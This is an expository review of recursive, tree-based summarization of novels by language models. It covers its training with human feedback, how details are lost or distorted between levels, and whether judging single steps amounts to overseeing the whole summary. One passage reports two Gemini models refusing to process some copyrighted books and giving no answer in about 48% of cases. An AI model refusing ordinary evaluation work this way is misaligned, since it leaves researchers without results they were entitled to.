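Recent novels are the most useful for these tests because a model is less likely to know them already, but researchers cannot publish their text. Kim and colleagues released their summaries and their readers' judgments without the books, and Chang and colleagues could not release the 100 books they had bought. Another team can buy the same books fairly cheaply, but to dispute a judgment it needs someone who has read the book, so it has to pay for readers again.

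Karpinska and colleagues withheld most of NoCha, partly because of copyright and partly to keep developers from training models on it. They offered to test new models themselves and prepared a public sample based on out-of-copyright classics. Two of Google's Gemini models refused to process some of the books, probably because of copyright, and gave no answer in about 48% of cases, so their scores cover only about half of the pairs.

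Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by using stories from Project Gutenberg, and they released their dataset under an open license. The stories date from the 1930s to the 1970s and have long been online, so models may have been trained on them. The answers were new when they published them in 2022, but these are public too, so later models may have been trained on both.

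## How a book is summarized in a tree of small steps

The method of Wu and colleagues has two parts, a rule for splitting a book and a model trained to summarize the pieces.

### The splitting rule

A simple program divides the book. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If not, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length and repeats the process on each piece, and the model then summarizes the joined summaries. This produces a tree in which each node is one summarizing task. The model summarizes the book's original text at the leaves and summaries at all the other nodes. A node's height is its longest distance down to a leaf, so leaves have height 0. Its depth is its distance from the root, the node that produces the summary of the whole book.

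A leaf covers about 600 tokens, and its summary can have at most 128. A node at height 1 joins 10 to 13 leaf summaries and produces up to 192 tokens. Higher nodes join up to 8 summaries, sometimes only 2, and produce up to 384 tokens. Eight summaries of 384 tokens would not fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, but these summaries were usually much closer to 192 tokens, the limit earlier in the project.

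The program removes publishing details and tries to cut the book at chapter breaks or blank lines, though it doesn't always succeed. A passage from the middle of a novel may still make little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same depth as will fit. To summarize pages 5 and 6, for example, it gets the text of those pages and the most recent summaries of pages 1 to 4. It gets nothing from later pages. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the original text of earlier pages, which worked less well because the window was too small.

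At a leaf, the passage and its summary leave 2,048 − 600 − 128 = 1,320 tokens for earlier summaries, enough for about ten full-length summaries covering the previous 6,000 tokens of the book. A model summarizing the hospital scene at the end of *Jacob's Ladder* would probably not have the summary of the bayonet attack near the beginning. The context can reach further back at higher nodes, because each earlier summary there covers more of the book. A height-1 node with ten full-length inputs has room for three earlier summaries, which cover about 18,000 tokens.

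The whole procedure fits in a few lines. The variable `earlier` holds the summaries produced so far at each depth and starts out empty.

```
function summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short enough for a leaf:
        material = text
    else:
        material = empty
        for each piece in split(text), in order:
            add summarize(piece, depth + 1) to material
    context = latest summaries in earlier[depth] that fit
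    result = model(context, material)
    add result to earlier[depth]
    return result

summarize(book, 0)
```

The function finishes one piece before it starts the next, so the model summarizes the first ten or so leaves and joins the summaries before moving on to the next group. Every input contains, in the same order, the earlier summaries, a separator, the text to summarize and the phrase "TL;DR:". This shared layout lets one model do every task in the tree. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for leaves and height-1 nodes, but a single model worked better.

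### One book from leaves to root

The books Wu and colleagues used averaged about 200 leaves, or 120,000 tokens. The table shows how a book of that size moves through the tree, assuming every summary reaches its length limit.

| Level | Nodes | Input to each node | Limit per summary | Text remaining | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original book | | | | 120,000 tokens | 100% |
| Leaves | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | 25,600 tokens | 21% |
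| Height 1 | 20 | 10 summaries | 192 tokens | 3,840 tokens | 3.2% |
| Height 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries | 384 tokens | 1,152 tokens | 1.0% |
| Root | 1 | 3 summaries | 384 tokens | 384 tokens | 0.3% |

The model writes 224 summaries for this book, 200 of them at the leaves. Most summaries were shorter than their limits, so less text would usually remain than the table shows. Wu and colleagues generally aimed to shrink the text by a factor of five to ten at each step, but less near the top, where a node may have only two or three summaries to join.

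A shorter work needs fewer levels. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that in OpenAI's published tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, the model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 totaling 692 words, and finally to one of 116 words. OpenAI presented the tree as a way to check the model's work, because a reader can trace a statement in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from.

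### Training on single steps

The program that splits the text needs no training, but the model that writes the summaries does. Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3 and followed the method of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which had worked well on short Reddit posts.

Labelers first wrote summaries, and the model learned to predict them word by word, which is called behavioral cloning. The model then produced two summaries of the same input, and a labeler chose the better one. Labelers judged whether each summary was accurate, covered what mattered and made sense on its own. They also judged how well it used its length, so that the model would not learn to write as much as possible.

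These choices trained a reward model, a second model that gives each summary a score r. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler will prefer one summary to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is about 73%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the summarizing model produces summaries and adjusts itself to get higher scores. A model trained only to raise its score may drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to like, so a penalty discourages it from moving far from where it started. For a summary y, the training maximizes the average of

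r(y) − β log(π(y) / π<sub>0</sub>(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current model produces y and π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability that the starting model does. Wu and colleagues used β = 0.02 for most runs. The penalty did not prevent every bad habit. At one point the model strongly favored summaries that began with someone's name and the word "reflects". For this reason, each new round of reinforcement learning started from the latest model trained on demonstrations, and not from the previous round's result.

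Once there were enough demonstrations to start from, comparisons were a better use of labelers' time than more demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tested this on the leaves with a model of 6 billion parameters. Trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the model did about as well as with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than with 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison also took only about a third as long to collect as a demonstration.

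Each summary is a separate task, and its reward does not affect any other node. A leaf summary that mentions the stabbing in *Jacob's Ladder* gets no extra reward if the root summary later depends on that fact.

The levels still affect one another through their inputs. A labeler can't work on a height-1 node without leaf summaries to join. Having people write all of them would have cost too much, so Wu and colleagues had their best existing model write them. If those summaries are poor, the labeler's time is largely wasted. Training also changes the leaf summaries, so the model's inputs at higher nodes always differ somewhat from the ones it was trained on.

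Wu and colleagues therefore trained from the bottom up, moving on whenever they judged the summaries good enough:

1. **First leaves.** The model trained only on the 10 to 13 leaves at the start of each book.
2. **First subtree.** They added the height-1 node that joins those leaves.
3. **Full tree.** They included nodes from every part of the book.

The third stage was disappointing. During reinforcement learning, the program picked a depth at random, then a node at that depth, and trained on that node and the ones directly below it. So only about a third of the training tasks were leaves, although leaves make up about 90% of the tree in the table. The best full-tree model was better than the first-subtree model at the higher nodes but worse at the lower ones, and the two models' summaries of whole books were about equally good. A later full-tree model was worse at every height. Wu and colleagues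 had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

They advised anyone repeating the work to use shorter leaves. The reward model had worked better on Reddit posts than on 600-token passages, and they thought that with shorter passages they would have learned much sooner whether the method was working.

### Keeping the tree without the training

By 2023 general-purpose models could summarize a passage when instructed to, so researchers could use the tree without training a model for the task. Chang and colleagues described two ways of doing this. Both begin by cutting a book of L tokens into about L/C chunks of at most C tokens each.

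Of the two methods, **hierarchical merging** is closer to the original procedure. The model first summarizes each chunk separately. A program then groups as many neighboring summaries as fit in the context window, and the model merges each group into one summary. Grouping and merging repeat until one summary is left. If a summary is too long, the model tries again.

**Incremental updating** keeps one running summary instead of building a tree. The model summarizes the first chunk, then goes through the rest of the book in order, receiving the current summary with each new chunk and revising the summary to cover both. Chang and colleagues found that models kept adding material and seldom removed any, so the method needed a separate instruction to shorten the summary whenever it passed the length limit.

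| Step | What the model receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: summarize a chunk | That chunk | Anything else from the book |
| Merging: join summaries | Neighboring summaries and, where available, earlier ones from the same level | The original text and later parts of the book |
| Updating: revise the summary | The running summary and the next chunk | The original text of earlier chunks and anything later |
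| Updating: shorten the summary | The running summary | The original text |

In Wu and colleagues' version, the model received summaries of earlier text even when summarizing a leaf. Chang and colleagues supplied earlier summaries only when merging, so the model summarized a chunk near the end of a novel without being told who the characters were. Incremental updating avoids this problem, but the summary has to retain information from the beginning of the book through many revisions.

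*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) counts how often text is revised in a similar problem, reducing N retrieved passages to M. Merging them one after another can rewrite the same passage N − M times, while merging them in pairs, level by level, rewrites it only about log<sub>2</sub>(N/M) times. A 120,000-token book has 59 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so by this count the first chunk could be revised 58 times in a running summary but only 6 times in a tree of pairs, and fewer if each node joins more than two summaries.

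Chang and colleagues' results suggest that repeated revision makes a summary less coherent. They measured coherence by having GPT-4 look for confusing sentences in each summary. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 found nothing confusing in 79% of the sentences that Claude 2 wrote by incremental updating, compared with 91% for hierarchical merging. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, both methods scored about 91%. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so the larger chunks reduced the number of updates per book from about 92 to 2.

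Four people also compared 100 pairs of summaries that GPT-4 had written with the two methods. They preferred merging in 54 cases and updating in 44, but found the updated summary more detailed in 83.

Both methods remain in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used them to summarize a chosen aspect of a book's story, and again gave 2,048 tokens as a typical chunk size. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) used a tree with only two levels. "Workers" summarize parts of a book, and a "manager" combines their summaries without receiving the book. In one version, another model, the planner, writes the instructions for the workers and the manager.

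The merging step can also use some of the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025) tried this on 194 recent books in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They used chunks of 8,000 tokens, although their models could take in 128,000, to get enough merging steps to study. In the most successful version, a program selected important sentences from each chunk and passed them up the tree alongside the summaries.

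Ou and Lapata scored the results by how many facts they shared with professionally written plot summaries. With the larger of their two models, the score rose from 42.2 for ordinary merging to 45.6. When the selected sentences replaced the summaries entirely, it fell to 23.5. Original sentences often devote many words to one event or to casual dialogue, so fewer of the book's events fit into the same space.

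### Deciding where to divide

In the general scheme behind Wu and colleagues' work, a model can either answer a task or first produce a smaller task to be answered. It produces these smaller tasks one at a time, so each can depend on the previous answers. For the book project, Wu and colleagues used a program to divide the text and trained the model only to answer. This made the experiment much simpler, but the program divided each book without regard to the story. Changing only a random number moved the cuts slightly and produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

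The researchers also tried tailoring the summaries to a question, without changing how the text was divided. At every node, they told the model to answer the question from the text it was given or, if it couldn't, to summarize whatever was relevant. They judged that the final outputs correctly answered 29 of 100 NarrativeQA questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Some of the other questions were unanswerable because the dataset had supplied the wrong book. The improvement is large, but it requires rerunning the whole tree for every question, which would mean 224 summaries each time for the book in the table. Recursive language models go further by letting the model write code to search and divide the text as it chooses.

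Several recent systems divide the text by scene. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) grouped eight scenes at a time. A model first rewrote the dialogue as third-person prose, then summarized each group. It then shortened the joined summaries piece by piece, for up to ten rounds, until they approached a target length. On film scripts, rewriting the dialogue raised a measure of similarity to human-written summaries from 63.9 to 65.7, a fairly small gain for an extra pass over the whole text.

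In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarized about 6,000 Project Gutenberg books by scene, then by chapter, then as a whole. A model divided the text into scenes where the place, time, viewpoint or purpose changed. It also rated each scene from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as action, dialogue and pacing, and used the ratings to write the summary, because a plain account of events tends to lose these qualities. The summaries were lists of points, usually 10 to 20 words each, which are easier to recombine than paragraphs.

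Most of the work in such a tree is near the bottom. Zierstek and colleagues processed 300 books with a 32-billion-parameter model, then used its output to train a faster 14-billion-parameter model, which handled the scenes and chapters of the other 5,700 books. The larger model still did the book-level work. They built these trees to train a model that writes novels. Their main evaluation was of that model's writing, so it doesn't show how accurate the summaries were.

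In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata also had a model divide each chapter into scenes, but grouped the scenes by content instead of by position. Their bottom-up method puts related scenes together, even if they are far apart in the book, summarizes each group, and groups the summaries. In their top-down method, a model receives short descriptions of all the scenes at once, names the main storylines, and divides these into more specific ones over four levels. A specific storyline can belong to several broader ones, so the result is not strictly a tree.

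Top-down construction gave better answers on all three question-answering tests, but it loses part of what made the original procedure useful for oversight. Naming the main storylines requires considering the whole book, even if only through scene descriptions, so a person could not check that step by reading a few hundred words.

These newer trees are often used to find passages in the book. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a two-level tree to write one summary of a long text, then gave that summary to both the program that searches for passages and the model that answers the question. In *Storyline Trees*, the answering model starts with 20 scenes and an outline of the tree. It can either answer or pick a storyline, and if it picks one, the program uses the storyline's title to search for up to 20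 more scenes. This can continue for ten rounds. The model always receives the scenes' original text.

With this method, the smaller of Ou and Lapata's two models scored 59.5% on LiteraryQA, compared with 53.3% for repeated searching without the tree. Dividing the book into scenes also worked better than dividing it into chapters or using two automatic ways of cutting by topic, with a lead of two to five points over the best alternative on each test. But for two kinds of question on NovelQA, another test using whole novels, the tree did not beat a rival method that divides the book into chunks. The two methods scored about the same on questions that required several pieces of evidence (30.5% for the tree against 30.7%), and the tree did worse on questions about relationships between characters (38.4% against 42.8%). Ou and Lapata thought the relationship questions probably depend on small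 details in particular scenes.

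## What is lost and distorted from one level to the next

A summary tree has to discard more than 99% of a novel, so leaving things out isn't a failure in itself. The tree fails when the final summary omits something readers need or states something untrue. Wu and colleagues and their labelers found both problems. They listed these faults, roughly from the most frequent and serious to the least:

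1. The model confused characters, crediting people with other people's actions or getting their relationships wrong.
2. It included disconnected, unimportant details and missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.
3. It listed events without drawing out what they amounted to, such as a character's state of mind.
4. It gave more weight to the earlier parts of a book.
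5. It handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly.
6. It occasionally picked a quotation that misrepresented a character, for example someone who was hiding their identity.

These faults are in the finished summaries, so the list doesn't show at which level each arose. Some are mistakes that a better model might avoid, but others come from dividing the book.

### Details that look minor at the time

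A model summarizing an early chapter of a mystery can't identify which details will turn out to be clues. Muddy boots by a door might matter only because of something a detective says 300 pages later. In a summary of at most 128 tokens, leaving out the boots is sensible, and a labeler who saw only that passage would probably agree. But higher nodes work from the summary, so they can't restore the boots. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper about training models to keep a running summary, similarly notes that a detail dropped during repeated revision is lost unless the model comes across it again.

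A theme can disappear from the final summary even when every chapter summary is reasonable. Wu and colleagues gave the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details across a book. Each detail is too slight to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary may miss one of the book's main subjects.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* separates this kind of loss from ordinary mistakes. The score of its system of workers and a manager, as a share of the ideal score, is the product of three fractions:

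ρ<sub>system</sub> = ρ<sub>task</sub> × ρ<sub>aggregator</sub> × ρ<sub>model</sub>

Here ρ<sub>task</sub> is the share of the ideal score that the best possible manager could achieve if every worker did its job perfectly. The second fraction compares the actual manager with the best possible one, and the third reflects the workers' mistakes. If all three are 0.9, the system gets 73% of the ideal score. Better models can raise the second and third fractions, but ρ<sub>task</sub> depends on what the workers need to pass on.

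One example is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its own part, the manager can't work out the answer, even though no worker has made a mistake. Asking each worker for its two smallest numbers solves the problem. An equivalent instruction for a mystery is harder to write before anyone knows the ending. Wu and colleagues came closest when they gave the model a question at every node, because the question indicated what would matter later.

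Lost details also matter when summaries are used only to find passages in the original text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) compared a search that goes through chapter summaries with one that searches passages directly. On NovelQA, the two were about equal overall, with 55.7% and 56.8% of questions answered correctly. The direct search did better on questions that a single passage could answer, such as those about settings and characters.

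### Misread passages and mixed-up characters

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only a short passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

A mistake like this can become more convincing as it moves up the tree. The next node receives a plain statement about marriage, with no sign that it was a guess. If that node repeats the statement, a labeler who compares its output with its input will find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues told labelers to mark uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]", but this only helps if the writer notices the ambiguity and every later summary keeps the bracket.

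*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far facts can drift when models translate short texts into another language and back up to 100 times, working only from the previous version each time. In one news report, a lorry driver was fined after his load wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth it had received $50,000 in compensation. After two rounds, however, only small details had changed. A summary tree usually has just four steps, and each one shortens the text a great deal, so this slow drift is probably a smaller danger than omission.

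Confusion between characters was the most serious fault on the labelers' list. Wu and colleagues blamed unclear pronouns and long dialogues, and thought that joining summaries probably made the problem worse. Finn, the central character of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one model-written summary, the crash instead kills Finn's best friend, Mo, who later appears at a wedding, noticing her mother standing alone. In a summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, the main character's brother dies of a heroin overdose twice, once as "Buzz" and once as "Nana".

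When two summaries use different names, whoever joins them can't check the original passage, so the easiest solution is to keep both names. Stronger models made similar mistakes. Chang and colleagues found a GPT-4 summary that identified a character's parents correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

### A simple model of loss

As an illustration with invented survival rates, suppose that a fact readers need survives each step independently with probability q. A typical tree has four steps (the leaf, height 1, height 2 and the root), so the fact reaches the final summary with probability q<sup>4</sup>.

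| Chance of surviving one step (q) | One fact, mentioned once | Two facts, both needed | One fact, mentioned in three distant places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The third column applies to questions like the one about *Jacob's Ladder*, where the stabbing and the death must both survive. The probability of that is q<sup>8</sup>. The last column assumes that the three mentions come together only at the root. Each mention has to survive three steps to get there, which has probability q<sup>3</sup>. At least one must reach the root, and the root summary must include it, so the probability is q × (1 − (1 − q<sup>3</sup>)<sup>3</sup>).

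Repetition therefore helps a great deal, and novels have plenty of it. After an important death, other characters mourn, investigate or talk about it for chapters. Even a clue may be repeated if the detective explains it at the end. The hospital scene in *Jacob's Ladder* doesn't help in this way, because it doesn't name the injury.

Real losses are not independent, however. A fact that survives the first step usually looks important, so it is more likely to survive the next. Suppose that half the facts always survive and the other half survive each step with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first step is still 0.9, but 70% of the facts reach the final summary, instead of the 66% in the table.

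*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in a different task, in which models edited documents and then undid the edits, over 50 round trips. Damage kept accumulating, but round trips 5 to 25 caused two to three times as much as round trips 25 to 50, perhaps because the most fragile material is lost first.

Dependence can also increase the loss. The same model summarizes every chapter, so if it omits one hint of resentment as too minor, it will probably omit the others for the same reason. Three mentions would then help much less than the table suggests.

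*ConCise* (2026) uses information theory to argue that early facts decay each time a model rewrites a summary. But the inequality it relies on shows only that rewriting can't add information about a fact that later text never repeats. A careful summarizer with enough room could keep the fact intact at every step, so how quickly facts disappear is an empirical question.

### Why whole books get lower ratings than single steps

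Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the outputs of any single kind of step in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors from every level accumulating in the final summary.

The two ratings also use different standards. Labelers rate a step only against its input, so they don't penalize it for false statements already in that input, while someone who has read the book counts every false statement. The difference in ratings therefore can't be used to calculate the loss at each step. It does show that steps throughout the tree can be rated well even when the summary of the book is much weaker.

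Training changes the model's summaries, so the higher nodes receive inputs unlike those the model learned from. Wu and colleagues called this auto-induced distributional shift. The effect is stronger higher in the tree, where more of the input has passed through the model, and later in the book, because the model receives its own earlier summaries as context.

Wu and colleagues did not measure this shift systematically, but they found that extra rounds of training on leaves generally improved the ratings at height 1, so the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones. Poor inputs also make supervision harder. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which may be one reason training on the full tree gave disappointing results.

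The preference for early material has no agreed explanation. It may come partly from the training, much of which used the openings of books. Chang and colleagues saw the opposite tendency when Claude 2 read chunks of 88,000 tokens. The model concentrated on the end and, in one family saga, left out the entire first generation.

### Few measurements by level

*RAPTOR* (2024), which presents a method for building a tree of summaries to help find passages, includes a rare check of individual nodes. The method's developers read 150 nodes from 40 stories and found that six (4%) contained something that the text below them in the tree did not support, such as a claim that two characters were sisters. None of these errors reached a higher node, and the developers saw no effect on question answering.

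This is evidence that errors don't always move up the tree, but six errors is a very small sample. Even if 39% of errors normally moved up, there would be a 5% chance that none of the six did. The check also covered invented content but not omissions, and RAPTOR's summaries shortened their inputs by 72%, less than the 80% to 90% that Wu and colleagues aimed for. *DTCRS* (2026), a newer method of the same kind, still relies on RAPTOR's result and a 2022 study to support its claim that slight errors do little harm.

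Ou and Lapata write that repeated merging can amplify details a model has made up, but their check of claims does not establish this. In summaries of one novel, 59.1% of the claims were correct after ordinary merging, compared with 60% when the model received the text all at once, cut off at its length limit.

Most other recent work does not directly measure the loss between levels. *LongNovel* tests how well models detect errors in summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long, so it varies text length, not the number of merges. Deng and colleagues gave models entire novels and found that the models struggled most with fine details, which suggests that some of the loss would occur even without recursive decomposition.

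Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, had a model write N questions about a passage at a given level of detail. If k of them can be answered from a summary, the summary's loss is N − k. They asked for summaries of increasing length, so their results show how much more is lost when a model writes a shorter summary. Each summary was written in a single step from a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Measuring loss this way at each level of a book's tree would replace the invented values of q with measured ones, but such measurements for whole novels are hard to find.

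### Remedies and their measured effects

Wu and colleagues' main remedy was to supply earlier summaries as context. In an early test, this made the model better at predicting labelers' summaries, which is only indirect evidence that it improves the summary of a book. The model can learn from earlier summaries who a character is, but not which details will matter later. It can also repeat their mistakes, such as the wrong name for the narrator.

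Another option is to return to the original text while merging summaries. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labelers and the model consult the book when summaries were confusing or contradictory. They did not try it, because their models could not take in enough text and consulting the book would have made the labelers' work harder.

Ou and Lapata's method of passing selected sentences from the book up the tree is a version of this without labelers. It worked best when the sentences supplemented the model's summaries instead of replacing them. In the check of one novel, supplementing increased the share of correct claims from 59.1% to 72.7%. Those percentages could come from as few as 22 claims per summary, in which case the difference is only three claims.

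Automatic comparisons with the books themselves were less encouraging. One score fell from 39.1 to 37.6 and another rose from 57.8 to 58.5, so there is still little evidence that supplementing makes summaries more accurate. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from many documents, still adopted the idea. It describes the method as replacing summaries with source text, which was the less successful version on books.

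Larger chunks reduce the number of levels, but each step has to discard more. Going from 120,000 tokens to 384 in four steps means shortening the text by an average factor of about 4 per step, compared with about 18 in two steps. With fewer steps, a fact has fewer chances to be lost, but it may be more likely to be lost at each one.

Giving the model more text at once has had mixed results. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, larger chunks did not make merged summaries more coherent, though a coherence score doesn't measure whether events are missing. Ou and Lapata kept the chunks the same but raised the limit on source text in each merge, using the version of their method in which source text replaces the summaries. With their smaller model, the score for shared facts rose from 23.3 at 8,000 tokens to 27.9 at 32,000, still well below the 37.8 for ordinary merging.

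Large chunks also make the tree much less useful for oversight, because a person reading at the labelers' speed of 600 tokens per 2.5 minutes would need about six hours to read an 88,000-token chunk.

ConCise avoids repeated rewriting by adding conclusions to a list that it never compresses again. This protects early facts, but the list keeps growing, so a long enough book would require another round of summarizing. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a method for summarizing large collections of texts, checks a summary for missing claims and restores them. The number of missing claims stayed high over repeated passes and tended to rise, partly because the system writes new summaries each time, which can lose the restored claims again. The check may also count a claim as missing when the summary covers it in more general terms. A theme spread thinly across a novel would be harder to restore, because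 it might never have been listed as a claim.

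## Does judging every step amount to judging the whole summary?

Labelers rated each step only against its input, so a summary could get the top rating even if it repeated a false statement from one of the summaries it combined. Wu and colleagues' method works as oversight only if highly rated steps still produce a good summary of the book.

To state this exactly, let x(v) be the text the model receives at node v and y(v) the summary it writes there. At a leaf, x(v) is a passage from the book. At a higher node, it is the joined summaries from the level below. Let s(y, t) be the rating a careful judge gives summary y after comparing it with text t, and let B be the whole book. Then:

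- local score of v = s(y(v), x(v))
- whole-book score = s(y(root), B)

Even if every local score is high, the whole-book score may be low. The root also has a local score, but it comes from comparing the final summary with the few summaries it joins. In training, nobody compares the final summary with the book itself.

### A story that passes every check

In an invented three-chapter wartime story, Mrs. Lane is ill at home with her younger son, Daniel, while her elder son, Peter, is in the army.

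| Chapter | Small detail in the text | Summary of the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter's letter misspells "receive" | A letter from Peter, who is in the army, cheers his sick mother. She and Daniel decide to sell their horse to pay the doctor. |
| 2 | Daniel buys writing paper at the market | Daniel sells the horse after hard bargaining and pays the doctor. Another letter comes from Peter. |
| 3 | Mrs. Lane tells Daniel fondly that he never could spell "receive" | Mrs. Lane recovers by spring. She and Daniel buy a foal. |

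The model joins these into a final summary: "Letters from Peter, a soldier, comfort his mother during an illness, while his brother Daniel sells their horse to pay the doctor. She recovers, and she and Daniel buy a foal."

Readers of the whole story know that Daniel wrote the letters and that his mother knew it. But a labeler who had only the first chapter would not object to a summary that left out a spelling mistake, and the writing paper and the joke look just as minor in their own chapters. The final summary includes everything important from the three chapter summaries it combines. Every step therefore deserves full marks, yet the final summary misses the point of the story and credits the letters to the wrong brother.

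### Which qualities carry over

Labelers judged summaries mainly on accuracy (faithfulness), coverage and coherence. High local scores have different consequences for each.

Faithfulness can carry over from the steps to the whole. If the leaf summaries are true of the book, and every statement in each higher summary follows from the summaries it combines, then the final summary must also be true. People can check each step separately, so nobody has to read the whole book.

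This argument holds only if labelers catch nearly every unsupported statement, because errors add up. If each of four steps makes 2% of statements false, up to 8% of the statements that pass through all four could be false. The share could be higher in the final summary, because a misreading that makes a passage more dramatic also makes it look more important. OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when in the play he buys it for himself. The likely source is a line he speaks to the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee". By Dynamically Typed's count, that tree contained 80 summaries, so one bad leaf summary would barely lower the average local score, but it could still make the final summary's ending wrong.

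Ought's experiment with film reviews shows how hard it is to catch unsupported steps. In 9 of the 25 arguments for false claims, the judges found at least one step very unlikely to hold, compared with 1 of the 24 arguments for true claims. Under one scoring rule, however, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four plausible subclaims supported it, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The expert writing rebuttals could not point out this gap because rebuttals could contain only quotations.

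Faithfulness also depends on whether a passage means the same thing in the book as it seems to mean alone. Ought found that a false claim could have a probability above 0.6 given a quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. In some cases, a quotation of 300 characters instead of 200 would have corrected the impression. In others, the necessary context was scattered across a review of about 5,000 characters. Similarly, a longer leaf would have shown that the "hand" in *Pride and Prejudice* was for a dance, but no leaf confined to the first chapter of the Lane story could show who wrote Peter's letter.

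Judging the coverage of every step does not amount to judging the coverage of the whole summary, and more careful labelers would not solve the problem. Two novels could have identical first chapters that mention a pair of muddy boots and a torn ticket. In one novel the boots are later the clue that solves a murder, and in the other the ticket is. The summary of the first chapter has room for only one of these details. The model gets only that chapter, so it has no basis for summarizing it differently for each novel, and a labeler with the same text has no basis for rating the summaries differently. Whatever rule the labeler follows, it will favor the wrong detail for at least one of the novels.

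Labelers at higher levels don't see the missing detail either, so they can't penalize its omission. The instructions may even have encouraged leaving it out. Wu and colleagues asked labelers to penalize small details included gratuitously, which is sensible for a summary someone will read, but a leaf summary that kept the boots in case they mattered later could lose marks.

Sometimes the important content comes from several details taken together. Ought found that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect for six of the 12 true claims that failed under the same scoring rule. In one review, a paragraph about a character's run of bad luck made the film sound good, although no single sentence did. The judges received short quotations, which could not easily convey the whole paragraph's effect. A theme that builds slowly through a novel presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

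Coherence is much simpler to judge, because a person only has to read the final summary. Labelers ignored the source when they scored coherence, so s(y, t) is the same for every text t, and the root's local score is also its whole-book score. Wu and colleagues thought that more training on the final summaries could in theory make them read less like lists of events, but training at the higher nodes proved difficult.

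A coherent summary can also be wrong, as the summary of the Lane story is. People who had read *In an Instant* gave the model's summary in which the crash kills the wrong girl 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy and 2.0 for coverage, but 3.0 for coherence. It scored 4.5 for abstraction, which rewards describing larger developments instead of listing events. The best human summary of the book scored 7.0 for accuracy but only 3.0 for abstraction.

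### What happened when the model trained on more of the tree

Since the reward for one node did not affect any other, the model gained nothing by keeping a detail that a later step might need. Passing the reward for a higher summary down to the summaries it combined could help preserve such details, but only if that reward reflected a comparison with the book. If the higher summary were judged only against its inputs, the model might get a higher reward by leaving complications out of the leaf summaries, because simple, consistent inputs are easier to summarize well.

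The experiments gave little evidence that supervising more of the tree improved the final summaries. Readers rated the first-subtree model and the best full-tree model about equally. Wu and colleagues also compared the two on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, using the joined summaries from one level below the root. The first-subtree model scored slightly higher on single-word overlap (43.2 against 41.5) but slightly lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

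This counts somewhat against the idea that better steps produce a better whole summary, although the full-tree model's losses at the lower nodes may have canceled out its gains at the higher ones.

Wu and colleagues suggested several reasons why training on the full tree had been disappointing. Leaves made up a small share of the training tasks, labelers agreed less when the inputs were incoherent, and the team had done little tuning of the largest models because it took so much compute.

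Most of these reasons don't explain why the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. The researchers first suspected that the starting model or the reward model had deteriorated, but neither had become much worse at its task on the lower nodes, so they thought the problem was probably in reinforcement learning. Another possibility was that the last model had improved at the higher nodes but looked worse because its leaf summaries had changed. The decline is only weak evidence against supervising the higher nodes, because the researchers had no good explanation for it and random variation between training runs could also have caused it.

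Local ratings, which judge single steps, were still useful for comparing models. Wu and colleagues detected the decline from these ratings before anyone graded the whole-book summaries. They also tested different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. For the smaller model trained only on demonstrations, the best temperature for leaf summaries was also the best for whole books.

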